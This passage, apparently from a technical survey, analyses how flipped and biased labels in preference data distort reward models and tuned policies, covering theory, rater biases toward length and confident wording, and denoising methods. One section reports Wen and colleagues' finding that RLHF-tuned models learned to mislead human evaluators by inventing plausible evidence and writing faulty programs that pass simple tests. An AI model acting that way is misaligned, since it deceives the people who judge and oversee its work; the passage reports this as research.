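Randomly flipped Bradley–Terry votes, like the mistaken teacher's labels, imply reward gaps that are inconsistent across pairs. Suppose three responses to one prompt have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0. At 20% flips, the labels imply a gap of 0.99 for each neighboring pair and 1.32 between the best and worst responses, but the two neighboring gaps sum to 1.97 before rounding. If the dataset compares the three pairs equally often, the logistic loss is minimized by gaps of 0.79 between neighbors and 1.58 between best and worst. The 1.58 gap can exceed the limit of 1.39 because that limit applies to the labels on a single pair, not to a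 sum of gaps.

This changes what the tuned model does. Suppose the reference model produces the three responses equally often and $\beta$, the weight that holds the policy near the reference, is 1. With the true rewards, the optimal policy gives the best response 87% of the time and the worst 2% of the time. With the learned scores, it gives them 60% and 12% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.4 would repair the policy in this case, because the three learned scores are still evenly spaced. When the gaps shrink by different factors, no single value of $\beta$ restores the right proportions.

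The flips left the ranking intact here, as they always do when every pair of responses gets the same number of votes. A Bradley–Terry fit then orders the responses by their total wins, and the better of two responses wins more often against every opponent. Real datasets cover pairs much less evenly, and flips can then reverse the ranking. Suppose that response A is 4.2 better than C and the dataset compares the two directly. Response B is 4 better than C, but the dataset connects them only through a response D that lies halfway between. With 20% of labels flipped, the fitted gap between A and C is 1.33, while the two steps from C to B are 0.99 each and add up to 1.97. The model therefore scores B above the better response A, and more votes on the same pairs will not correct it. Even if A and B are also compared directly, with as many votes as each of the other three pairs, B still scores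 higher by 0.03.

Nishimori and colleagues claim to prove that the logistic loss leads to the correct ranking as long as every pair occurs in the data and the majority on each pair favors the better response. The example meets both conditions once each remaining pair receives a few votes, yet the ranking is still wrong. The proof relies on a result from ordinary classification, that the best model sides with the majority on every input. That result requires a model that can set the margin of each pair independently, which a Bradley–Terry model can't do because its margins are differences between scores. Without flips the problem disappears, since the true margins are also differences between scores and the model can match them.

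Flipped labels also have a stronger effect than correct ones on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Once the model scores the better response 4 above the other, a correct label pushes the margin up with a gradient of $\sigma(-4)$, about 0.018, and a flipped label pushes it down with a gradient of 0.982, so one flip offsets about 55 correct labels. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) compares the penalties that two older classification methods assign to an example with a strongly negative margin $m$. AdaBoost's exponential loss is $e^{-m}$, or about 55 at a margin of −4. The logistic loss is about $-m$, or 4, which makes it much less sensitive to noise. The logistic loss still has no upper limit, and a model with few features can lower it on a flipped pair only by changing its scores for other pairs as well.

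### Long and Servedio's four examples

Long and Servedio (2009) proved this weakness formally in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*. They studied boosting, a family of methods that classify by a weighted vote of simple rules. Their construction applies directly to preference pairs because a reward model that is linear in a few features scores a pair by the feature differences between its two responses, just as their classifier scores an example by its features.

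Let a reward model see only two features of a response, its accuracy and its polish, and learn one weight for each. Raters care only about accuracy, and the true reward is 40 times the accuracy feature. The dataset holds many votes on each of four pairs, 20% of them flipped:

| Pair | Accuracy difference | Polish difference | True gap | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive pair | 1 | 0 | 40 | 1.57 |
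| Two "penalizer" pairs, each | 0.05 | −0.05 | 2 | −0.02 |
| "Puller" pair | 0.05 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.56 |

Without flips, training would find the true weights, 40 for accuracy and 0 for polish, and rank all four pairs correctly. With flips, those weights would give each flipped label on the decisive pair a loss of about 40, or 8 averaged over all the pair's labels. A margin of 1.39 gives an average loss of only 0.5, so the weight on accuracy drops to around 1.6.

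At that weight, the small accuracy differences in the other three pairs produce reward gaps of only 0.08, but 73% of their labels favor the better response, which a gap of 0.99 would fit best. Only a change in the weight on polish can still raise these margins. Increasing it raises the puller's margin five times as much as it lowers each penalizer's, so the loss keeps falling until the weight reaches 1.91. By then the margins of both penalizer pairs have turned negative, and the model prefers polished answers to accurate ones on half of the dataset.

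Long and Servedio prove that such a set of four examples exists for every flip rate between 0 and 50% and for every loss that is smooth and convex, never increases with the margin, has a negative slope at zero and approaches zero for large margins. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates the theorem and lists the logistic function among the losses it covers. The examples depend on the loss and the flip rate, and a low flip rate requires an even greater contrast between the decisive pair and the others. The original theorem assumes that the clean labels are always right, with no honest minority votes. Under that assumption, the same four pairs give the penalizers a margin of −0.05.

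Limiting the total size of the weights in advance does not help, nor does stopping the booster after a fixed number of rounds. In a separate experiment with yes-or-no features and a flip rate of 10%, LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, had an average training error of 30%.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the linear model causes this result, not the convex loss that later writers mostly blamed. On the original examples, the best prediction under flips gives every correct label a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, which still classifies everything correctly. This prediction minimizes the logistic loss, but a linear model cannot represent it. When Mansour and colleagues ran a booster with a convex loss on decision trees and other more flexible models, it learned the best predictor at any noise level. Long and Servedio's own explanation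 is compatible with this. A linear model has to choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses, while an unrestricted model can give all errors the same small loss by being equally unsure everywhere.

For a reward model built from a language model, the theorem therefore shows one way that random flips can do harm, but it does not estimate how much harm they typically do. A linear layer on frozen features comes closest to the case that Long and Servedio analyzed. Tuning the whole network gives it much more freedom to assign the decisive pair a modest score without losing accuracy elsewhere. But it must still express every preference as a difference of two scores, and that constraint was enough to reverse A and B above. A flexible network can also memorize individual flips when each pair has only one label, and an argument that assumes many votes per pair does not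 cover this problem.

### What flips cost in data

Flips also make every label less informative. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which limits how precisely any unbiased method can estimate a quantity. With $n$ labels that each carry information $I$, the variance of the estimate is at least $1/(nI)$. For a label that favors A with probability $\tilde P$, the information about the gap is

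$$I = \frac{(d\tilde P/d\Delta)^2}{\tilde P(1-\tilde P)} = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,[\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))]^2}{\tilde P(1-\tilde P)}.$$

At a tie, $\sigma(\Delta)$ and $\tilde P$ are both one half, and the information is $(1-2\varepsilon)^2/4$. A clean label carries $1/4$. Dividing one by the other gives the number of noisy labels that are worth one clean label:

| Flip rate | Noisy labels needed per clean label, near a tie |
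|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.25 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |

Near a tie, raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% less than doubles the number of pairs needed for the same precision, whereas raising it from 30% to 40% quadruples it. A dataset of 20,000 pairs is equivalent to about 7,200 clean pairs at 20% flips and 800 at 40%.

The calculation assumes that the flip rate is known and only the gap is unknown. It also gives the smallest loss, which grows as pairs become more lopsided. With 20% flips, it takes 5.2 noisy labels to match one clean label at a gap of 2, and 26 at a gap of 4. The information in a lopsided pair comes from its rare dissenting votes. At a gap of 4, about 2% of honest raters choose the worse response, and that share distinguishes a gap of 4 from a gap of 5. With 20% flips the share rises to 21%, and nearly all of those votes are flipped labels.

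Finding out which of two responses is better takes fewer labels than measuring the reward gap between them. At a true gap of 0.5, a majority vote needs about 42 clean labels to pick the better response 95% of the time, or about 123 labels when 20% are flipped. When the gap is large, a few votes are enough to identify the better response, even with flipped labels.

In practice, a reward model pools information across pairs that share features, so it doesn't need 123 votes on each pair. But the information bound still applies to the shared weights, and no change to the loss can recover what the flips removed. Nishimori and colleagues trained a logistic reward model on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was the better one. Raising the flip rate from 0 to 40% cut its accuracy from 89.8% to 58.3%. By the near-tie calculation, 10,000 labels with 40% flipped carry about as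 much information as 400 clean ones.

### When risk can stay near zero

The ranking is fairly robust to random flips, and more data can offset the lost information. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a version of this robustness for DPO and related losses. They define risk as the share of new pairs on which the model's margin is not positive. Under several assumptions about the task, the data and the training, this risk can stay close to zero as the flip rate rises, up to a limit somewhat below 50%.

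The task is narrower than ordinary preference tuning. Every prompt has the same two possible responses, each a single token, such as "yes" and "no". The first is better for half of the prompts and the second for the other half, so the model has to learn a boundary between two groups of prompts. The model represents each prompt as an embedding, a vector that the last layer turns into token probabilities, and the proof tracks changes in that layer. The proof doesn't cover pairs of long answers that differ in many ways.

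Im and Li assume that the embeddings have length 1 and form two clusters, one for each kind of prompt. Within a cluster they follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the analogue of a normal distribution on a sphere. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster gathers around its center, and $2\phi$ is the angle between the centers. Each of the $N$ training pairs has its label flipped independently with probability $\varepsilon$.

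Training must also stop early, which is what makes the proof work. At the start of tuning every margin is zero, so every pair pulls with the same strength, whether its label is right or wrong. The first update moves the weights along the average of the embeddings, each counted as positive or negative according to its label. Flips shrink that average by the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ but on average leave its direction alone. Only sampling error turns it, by an amount that falls roughly as $\sqrt{\log N/N}$. The boundary is therefore nearly right as long as the shrunken average stays well above the sampling error, which gives the condition on the flip rate:

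$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right).$$

When all the premises hold, then with probability at least $1-4/N-8/(N^2d^2)$ the risk is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the embedding and $c$ is a constant. The flip rate does not appear in this bound, so the guarantee is equally strong at 5% and at 30% if both are below the limit. Concentration matters a great deal. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the exponent is about −82 at $\gamma=0.5$ and only −3.9 at $\gamma=0.1$.

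With too few pairs, the limit on $\varepsilon$ falls below zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. Solving the condition for $N$ shows that the required number of pairs grows at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$, apart from logarithmic factors. The factor $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ also appeared in the information calculation. Loosely concentrated data multiply the number of pairs needed.

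The separation premise is far stricter than the phrase "well separated" suggests. The formal version of the theorem requires

$$\frac{\gamma}{5(\gamma+2)} - \cos\phi - 2\sqrt{\delta} > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tan\phi \le \sqrt{\log N},$$

where $\delta$ limits how far the boundary may turn during training. The first fraction is always below one fifth, so $\cos\phi$ must be too, which puts the cluster centers more than 157 degrees apart. But then $\tan\phi$ exceeds $\sqrt{24}$, and the other condition demands more than $e^{24}$ pairs, about 26 billion. No preference dataset comes near that size. The upper limit on $\tan\phi$ is probably an artifact of the proof, since clusters that lie further apart should be easier to tell apart.

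Real embeddings are also much closer together. For Llama-3.1-8B, Im and Li report an average embedding length of about 140 and distances between the cluster centers of about 5 and 18 for two sets of statements about a model's traits. If both measurements refer to the same embeddings, the centers are only about 2 and 8 degrees apart. Even so, when they tuned the whole network, accuracy on the better-separated set held up at higher flip rates. Across models, the centers were furthest apart in an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which tolerated flips best, and closest together in a smaller model, which tolerated them worst. The experiments support the theorem's qualitative prediction in a range where its guarantee does not apply.

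If training continues well past the early phase, the margins grow and each flipped label begins to affect the updates more than a correct one. The four pairs from Long and Servedio's construction show this. One small step from zero, using all the labels, gives accuracy about ten times the weight of polish and ranks every pair correctly. The model misranks the two penalizer pairs only later, as it moves toward the minimum. Long and Servedio also show that stopping early does not help, but their result concerns boosters that fully optimize one weight in each round, so it does not contradict Im and Li.

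One part of the theorem holds even without separated or plentiful data. Changing the flip rate from $\varepsilon$ to $1-\varepsilon$ is equivalent, in distribution, to reversing every label, which reverses the model's predictions. The expected risk at a 50% flip rate is therefore exactly one half, and the risk curve has an inflection point there. Near 50%, the risk rises almost linearly with the flip rate. The rise is steep for well-separated data because the risk goes from near zero to one half over a short range.

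A model with low risk in this sense can still misestimate reward gaps. It can rank every new pair correctly but estimate a gap of 4 as 1.32.

The assumption that flips are independent is the one most likely to fail with human raters. Im and Li expect their result to hold when the flip probability varies from pair to pair, with the average rate in place of $\varepsilon$. That is reasonable if the variation is unrelated to the embeddings. If raters err more often on one kind of prompt, flips shrink some parts of the average more than others and change its direction, and more data from the same raters will not correct this.

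## Annotator errors that depend on the pair

Annotator noise is instance-dependent when the chance of a flipped label varies with the prompt or the responses, so the single rate $\varepsilon$ becomes a function $\varepsilon(x, A, B)$. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* splits the expected training loss on a rated response into $(1-\rho)$ times the loss against the correct label plus $\rho$ times the loss against wrong labels, where $\rho$ is the chance of an error on that response. Raters may err on 5% of ordinary answers but on 60% of some small group. Within that group, the wrong labels outweigh the right ones and training moves away from the true preference, even if the average error rate across the dataset is low.

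How much harm annotator errors cause depends on what the errors vary with. Near-tie errors happen when a rater can't see a small difference in quality. They become rarer as the difference grows, and they favor neither side. Raters who are impressed by length, confident wording or tidy formatting make style errors, which favor the same kind of response every time.

### Near-tie errors and style errors side by side

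Let one rater flip her vote with probability $\tfrac12 e^{-|\Delta|}$, which is 30% at a reward gap of 0.5, 7% at 2 and 1% at 4. Let another never slip, but vote as if the longer answer were worth 0.8 more than it is. The table gives the share of votes that go to the better answer:

| True gap | Careful raters | 20% random flips | Near-tie errors | Taste for length, shorter answer better | Taste for length, longer answer better |
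|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 55% | 43% | 79% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 83% | 77% | 94% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 97% | 96% | 99% |

Near-tie errors are fairly benign. They shrink a score gap of 0.5 to 0.19 but a gap of 4 only to 3.59, so a gibberish answer still scores far below a good one. The majority prefers the better response at every gap, so that response can eventually be identified with more votes. Until then, the reward model confuses only responses that hardly differ.

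Annotators' preference for length also causes the most errors on close pairs, since a bonus of 0.8 can reverse the majority only when the shorter answer is better by less than 0.8. Counting disagreements therefore won't separate these style errors from near-tie errors. But style errors add up over many pairs instead of canceling out as near-tie errors do.

### How a taste for length reverses a preference

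In the first row of the table, the shorter answer is better by 0.5, and careful raters pick it 62% of the time. With the bonus of 0.8, the longer answer leads by 0.3 and gets $\sigma(0.3)$, or 57%, of the votes. Random flips at a rate of 20% would instead have given about 57% of the votes to the shorter, better answer.

When annotators tend to prefer the wrong answer in a pair, collecting more votes makes a wrong verdict more likely. A single vote is wrong 57% of the time, the majority of 11 votes is wrong 69% of the time, and the majority of 101 votes is wrong 93% of the time. The majority of 1,001 votes is almost certainly wrong.

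No flip rate describes this rater well. When the longer answer is worse by 0.5, careful raters pick it 38% of the time and this rater picks it 57% of the time. Flips that were equally likely on every vote would have to occur at a rate of 80% to produce that difference. When the longer answer is better by 0.5, this rater picks it 79% of the time, which is more often than careful raters do, so no flip rate fits. Across the two pairs, this rater votes for the worse answer 39% of the time, compared with 38% for careful raters. An estimate of overall noise would barely reflect the bias, although the bias reverses the majority on one of the two pairs.

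The reward model's fit doesn't reveal the error either. Suppose the bonus is proportional to length, at 0.8 per hundred words. Then the true reward plus 0.008 per word fits all the votes exactly, including held-out votes from the same raters. Unlike randomly flipped labels, these votes fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but with the wrong reward.

Tuning then enlarges the error. If the reference model produces the two answers equally often, the optimal policy under the learned rewards gives the longer answer 57% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Under the true rewards, it would give the shorter one 99% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Lowering $\beta$ could correct for random flips that shrink all reward gaps evenly, but here it strengthens the preference for the wrong answer. The policy can also produce answers much longer than any in the data. With a length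 bonus of 0.8 per hundred words, 300 extra words outweigh a loss of 2 in real quality.

### What disagreements between raters reveal

The MultiPref dataset has 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four annotators, who could declare a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all the judgments were ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref diverged, as did 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5.

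Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. These make up more than a quarter of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and over 60% in HelpSteer2. If near ties caused most of these disagreements, raters on both sides should report only mild preferences. However, the definition of a diverging pair leaves out the mildest disagreements, so the shares of diverging pairs overstate how much of all disagreement involves strong preferences.

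A reward model's scores for the same kinds of pairs also suggest that many disputed pairs are not ties. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated 1–5 ratings and measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in held-out pairs. The average gap was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 where most saw a tie, 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on diverging pairs with significant preferences in both directions. But these gaps are predictions, and a model that has learned a style preference shared by most raters would predict a large gap on pairs that differ mainly in that style.

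Zhang and colleagues identified ten causes of disagreement, some more common than others. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity: how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format: paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
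| Complexity: how much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |
| One style of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal against compliance | 5% | 4% |
| Claimed lack of capability | 4% | 4% |

The samples were small, with 100 pairs from each dataset to develop the categories and 50 more to check them. The researchers agreed moderately on causes (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Verbosity is still the most common cause in both datasets.

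Disagreement over verbosity shows that raters' tastes differ, not that they share a bias towards length. In the worked example, if 70% of raters add 0.8 to the longer answer's score and the other 30% add 0.8 to the shorter one's, the shorter, better answer still wins 53% of the votes. The longer answer wins a majority only when about four in five raters favour length. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which ratings favoured longer answers in aggregate, so the direction of the bias is fairly well supported. Its size is less clear, because longer answers may also contain more of what the reader wanted.

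### How confident wording hides mistakes

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an experiment on assertive wording that compares raters with a more careful check. Five language models answered the same kinds of prompts under hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers, who were told to look up facts, marked errors in the 1,500 outputs. The three researchers also annotated 300 outputs themselves, about sixty for each instruction.

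With no instruction about tone, the crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.3% of outputs and the researchers in 20.3%. In authoritative outputs, the crowdworkers' rate fell to 2.2%, while the researchers' was 24.6%. In cautious outputs, the crowdworkers found more errors (7.1%) and the researchers fewer (12.5%). These rates exclude refusals. With about sixty outputs per instruction, the researchers' rates have a standard error of about five percentage points, so authoritative answers may not have contained more errors than ordinary ones. The gap between the two groups is much too large to be due to chance, and it grew with the confidence of the wording. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they concede that their annotations are not strictly unbiased.

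A second group of crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and these ratings correlated at 0.68 with perceived assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues note that either could cause the other. Quality ratings also rose with length until answers became repetitive.

Training on judgments like these can make raters' errors more frequent. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tuned seven-billion-parameter models on two tasks and asked people to judge the models' outputs before and after tuning. On the reading task, 35 evaluators saw the model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned bonuses for correct judgments.

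Tuning barely changed how often the models were right, but it raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points. Wen and colleagues then looked at questions the model got wrong both before and after tuning. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model trained on human judgments of arguments for that task, and from 47% to 70% with one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. On the programming task it rose from 30% to 48%. The evaluators put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the tuned model's programs. The tuned model invented more plausible evidence and kept its arguments consistent, and its faulty programs often passed the few simple tests evaluators wrote.

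In the first of these settings, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than tossing a coin and can't be explained by careless slips. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the tuned model misled people far less often, so the flawed reward is the likely cause.

These were verdicts on single answers from small models, and in the programming task the training reward was passing the two easiest tests, a stand-in for human judgment. The result still matters for preference data because the error rate depends on which model wrote the responses. A flip rate measured before tuning may be far too low for the next round of comparisons.

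### A denoising method under pair-dependent noise

Several methods try to find wrong labels during training, but their developers mostly test them on random flips. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tests one of these methods, RIME (Cheng et al., 2024), on errors that depend on the pair. RIME keeps labels that roughly match the reward model's prediction and reverses some that strongly contradict it. The tasks used simulated robots, so the results carry over to language models only by analogy.

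A scripted teacher always picked the better of two movements, and the researchers then reversed 10% to 40% of its labels by various rules. The table shows final returns at 40%, averaged over five runs, where higher is better:

| Which labels the researchers reversed | Running robot (HalfCheetah) | Walking robot (Walker) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 309 | 120 |
| Pairs of similar movements | 270 | 360 |
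| Pairs with the smallest reward-model margin | 2 | 113 |
| Pairs chosen by similarity and margin together | 0.04 | 170 |
| Pairs where RIME should be least able to notice | 26 | 217 |

On the running robot, RIME learned something from randomly corrupted labels but nothing when the errors fell on similar pairs with small margins. On the walking robot, most of the pair-dependent noise rules, including the one designed to defeat RIME, did less damage than random flips. Across three robots, eight kinds of pair-dependent noise and four corruption rates, the return was lower than with random flips in 65 of 96 cases. Returns often varied by 100 or more between runs, so many of the small differences mean little. The researchers also chose the mixing weight for one of the combined rules after trying several, which favors finding hard cases.

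The small-margin rule is harsher than the near-tie errors described above. A rater who guesses labels half of the close pairs correctly, but this teacher reverses the label on every one. The reward model is therefore consistently trained toward the wrong order on exactly the pairs it scores almost equally. The set of corrupted pairs also changes as the model learns.

Li and colleagues got labels with more natural errors by using a vision-language model as the teacher. When asked which of two images showed a pole on a cart standing more upright, the smallest model they tried, with seven billion parameters, was wrong 46% of the time, mostly when the two angles were similar. An agent trained on its labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for random flips at the same rate. With the larger teachers, random flips did less harm than the teacher's own mistakes. At an error rate of 7%,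 the return was −22 with random flips and −158 with the teacher's mistakes, but Li and colleagues ran these larger models only once each.

They also compared RIME with three methods that do not try to find wrong labels, and concluded that explicit denoising may not generalize. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on the running robot, 63% on the walking robot and 56% on a four-legged one. Four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time, so only the result for the running robot counts clearly against RIME.

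### Why the model's own margins cannot expose a learnable error

Like RIME, the DPO variant PLC-DPO (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) judges each label using a model that learned from the same labels. It trains with ordinary DPO at first, then compares each pair's margin with the running average. A high margin counts as evidence that the label is right, a very low one as evidence that it is flipped, and one near the average as evidence of a tie. In proportion to that evidence, the method reinforces the label, trains toward the opposite preference, or holds the margin near zero.

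This correction works for random flips because nothing about a pair predicts whether its label has flipped. A model that hasn't yet memorized individual pairs can only learn preferences that recur across many of them, and a flipped label conflicts with those preferences. But annotators' bias toward longer answers also recurs across many pairs, and "longer wins" is a much simpler rule than most of what makes an answer good. The model is therefore likely to learn it early, before the correction begins.

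In the worked example, a reward model that has fitted the votes puts the longer, worse answer ahead by 0.3. If a method assumes 20% random flips and weights each vote by the chance that it is genuine, Bayes' rule gives a vote for the longer answer a 16% chance of being a flip and a vote for the shorter one a 25% chance. The method therefore discounts the correct votes more heavily, which widens the margin and increases the discount further. The margin settles at 0.51, which is the right size but favors the worse answer, now predicted to win 62% of the time.

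A larger difference in length does more damage. If the longer answer has 300 extra words, with a bias of 0.8 per hundred words, and the shorter one is still better by 0.5, the longer one wins 87% of the votes. The remaining votes are all correct, but the same calculation gives each a 63% chance of being flipped. A method that reverses every label with more than a 50% chance of being flipped would reverse these too, leaving every label in favor of the worse answer.

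Comparing a label with those of similar examples can miss errors that raters make consistently. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* measures similarity with a frozen language model and leaves out ratings that fit poorly with the predictions for similar responses. If raters overrate every confident answer, those ratings all fit together, so the method may keep them. Stability checks have the same weakness. Cho and colleagues name length and confident wording among the causes of bad labels, and report that their method's decisions were stable in diagnostics for self-confirmation, but a bias that the model has fully learned would also give stable decisions. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use response lengths, among other features, to estimate each pair's flip probability, but they too fit that estimate to the observed labels.

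To detect a learnable error, a developer needs information beyond the same raters' votes. One option is to plant pairs in which one answer is a copy of the other padded with a hundred words of filler. Raters with no preference for length would split evenly or prefer the original. If the padded version wins 69% of the votes, the bonus for length is $\log(0.69/0.31)$, or 0.8. Filler probably makes an answer slightly worse, so the true bonus would be somewhat larger.

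## Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Nobody knows the exact flip rate of a real preference dataset, but researchers can flip a known share of its labels and measure the effect. The usual experiment reverses a random share of the labels, trains a model on the result, and compares it with a model trained on the original labels. Reward models look robust in this test when judged by how often they rank a pair correctly, but much less so when judged by their margins or the quality of the responses they select.

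### Reward models lose confidence before they lose accuracy

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four public datasets after flipping 30% of the labels. The base models ranged from 350 million to seven billion parameters. The table gives each model's accuracy on held-out pairs as a share of the peak accuracy it reached on that dataset.

| Dataset | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
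|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

Fourteen of the sixteen models kept between 88% and 96% of their peak. Performance on RewardBench, a public test whose pairs come from other sources, also held up until the flip rate reached 30–40%.

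These percentages overstate how well the models hold up, because random guessing already scores 50%. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of that means scoring 66.5%, which preserves about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 79%, as Llama2-7B did on HH-RLHF, would mean scoring 55%, which preserves about a quarter. The chat version of Llama2-7B kept 93%, but Meta had already tuned it on part of HH-RLHF, so it had probably learned much of what the labels teach before training on flipped ones.

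Accuracy holds up because it depends only on which response scores higher, and random flips mainly shrink the margins. Shen and colleagues saw this shrinkage in their models' predictions. As they raised the flip rate, the probabilities given to the chosen responses gathered around 0.5 for every model and dataset. This happened fastest on HH-RLHF and the Chatbot Arena votes. They interpreted the HH-RLHF result as a sign that its original labels were already noisier.

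Expected calibration error can improve while this happens. It groups predictions by stated probability and averages the gap between each group's stated probability and the observed frequency. For models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, it fell from 0.183 without added flips to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped, presumably because the first model was overconfident on unfamiliar pairs and the flips lowered its confidence. But a model that gives both responses in every pair a 50% chance has a calibration error of zero and cannot rank any responses, so a low error is weak evidence of a good model unless its accuracy is also high.

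In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on all 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, one built on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and one on Gemma-2-2B (two billion), and flipped between none and half of the labels. The average margin on held-out pairs halved at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. The compression formula for random flips predicts that margins halve at 25% on close pairs and sooner on lopsided pairs, so Gemma's figure is higher than the formula allows. Both figures come from smooth curves fitted through five flip rates, so the exact values deserve little weight.

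DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% up to a flip rate of 30%. At 10% flips it had dropped by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer looking only at accuracy would probably miss, since the standard error of one measurement on the 8,552 test pairs is about half a point. Yet the model trained with 10% flips ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained without flips. Most of these changes canceled out in the accuracy figure because the model newly contradicted the label on about 6% of pairs and newly agreed with it on about 5%. Some of the 11% may be ordinary variation between training runs, since two models trained on the same labels also disagree on some pairs.

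The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 without added flips to 0.29 at a flip rate of 30%. Even at 50%, where the labels carry no information, the model disagreed with the one trained without added flips on only 44% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected of two unrelated rankings. A shared preference for longer responses could explain part of this difference. A reward model trained on random labels therefore does not produce random scores, and whatever bias it develops will be the same each time someone retrains it.

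Which labels were flipped mattered as much as how many. Wu also reversed 30% of the labels in two other ways, first on the pairs with the largest margins and then on those with the smallest. Reversing the large-margin pairs left the signal largely intact, but reversing the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed it for both models. DeBERTa then disagreed with the clean model on 40% of test pairs, almost as often as after 50% random flips. Like the small-margin rule in Li and colleagues' robot experiments, reversing the small-margin pairs gets every close pair wrong, so it is much harsher than ordinary near-tie errors.

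"Corruption" also means different things in different experiments. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded judgments, replaces labels with arbitrary ones instead of reversing them. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half of the labels were arbitrary, and to 53.2% when all of them were. An arbitrary label on a two-way choice is right half the time, so 50% corruption would amount to a flip rate of 25%. Results from the two kinds of experiment are comparable only after this conversion.

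### How wrong test labels lower the score

Most of these accuracy figures come from test labels that are as doubtful as the training labels. Let a model pick the better response with probability $c$, and let a share $\varepsilon_t$ of the test labels be flipped at random. Its measured accuracy then follows the same formula as a judge's agreement with flipped labels:

$$c(1-\varepsilon_t) + (1-c)\,\varepsilon_t = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon_t)\left(c-\tfrac12\right).$$

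If a quarter of the test labels are flipped, a model that is right 90% of the time scores $0.9\times0.75 + 0.1\times0.25$, or 70%, and a perfect model scores 75%. A measured accuracy of 61%, like DeBERTa's, would correspond to a true accuracy of 72% at that flip rate.

Noisy test labels shrink all differences in accuracy between models by the same factor. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a ten-point drop in true accuracy is measured as a five-point drop. This makes models look more robust than they are, especially on a scale like the one Shen and colleagues use. A model whose true accuracy falls from 90% to 75% keeps 83% of its peak accuracy, but its measured accuracy falls from 70% to 62.5%, which is 89% of the measured peak.

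Random errors in the test labels do not favor either of two models on average. They make the better model harder to identify, but a larger test set solves that problem. Errors that the test labels share with the training labels, such as a preference for long answers, favor the model that has learned them, and adding test pairs only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

### What happens to a policy

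Gao and colleagues extended the experiment to the language model itself. For each of two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering in a helpful dialogue, they tuned T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, on example responses. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from the tuned model and grouped them into four pairs. A gold reward model with 11 billion parameters, built from T5-XXL, then scored every response. Its scores, rather than the raters' original labels, determined the correct label for each pair, and a simulated rater corrupted a chosen share of these labels.

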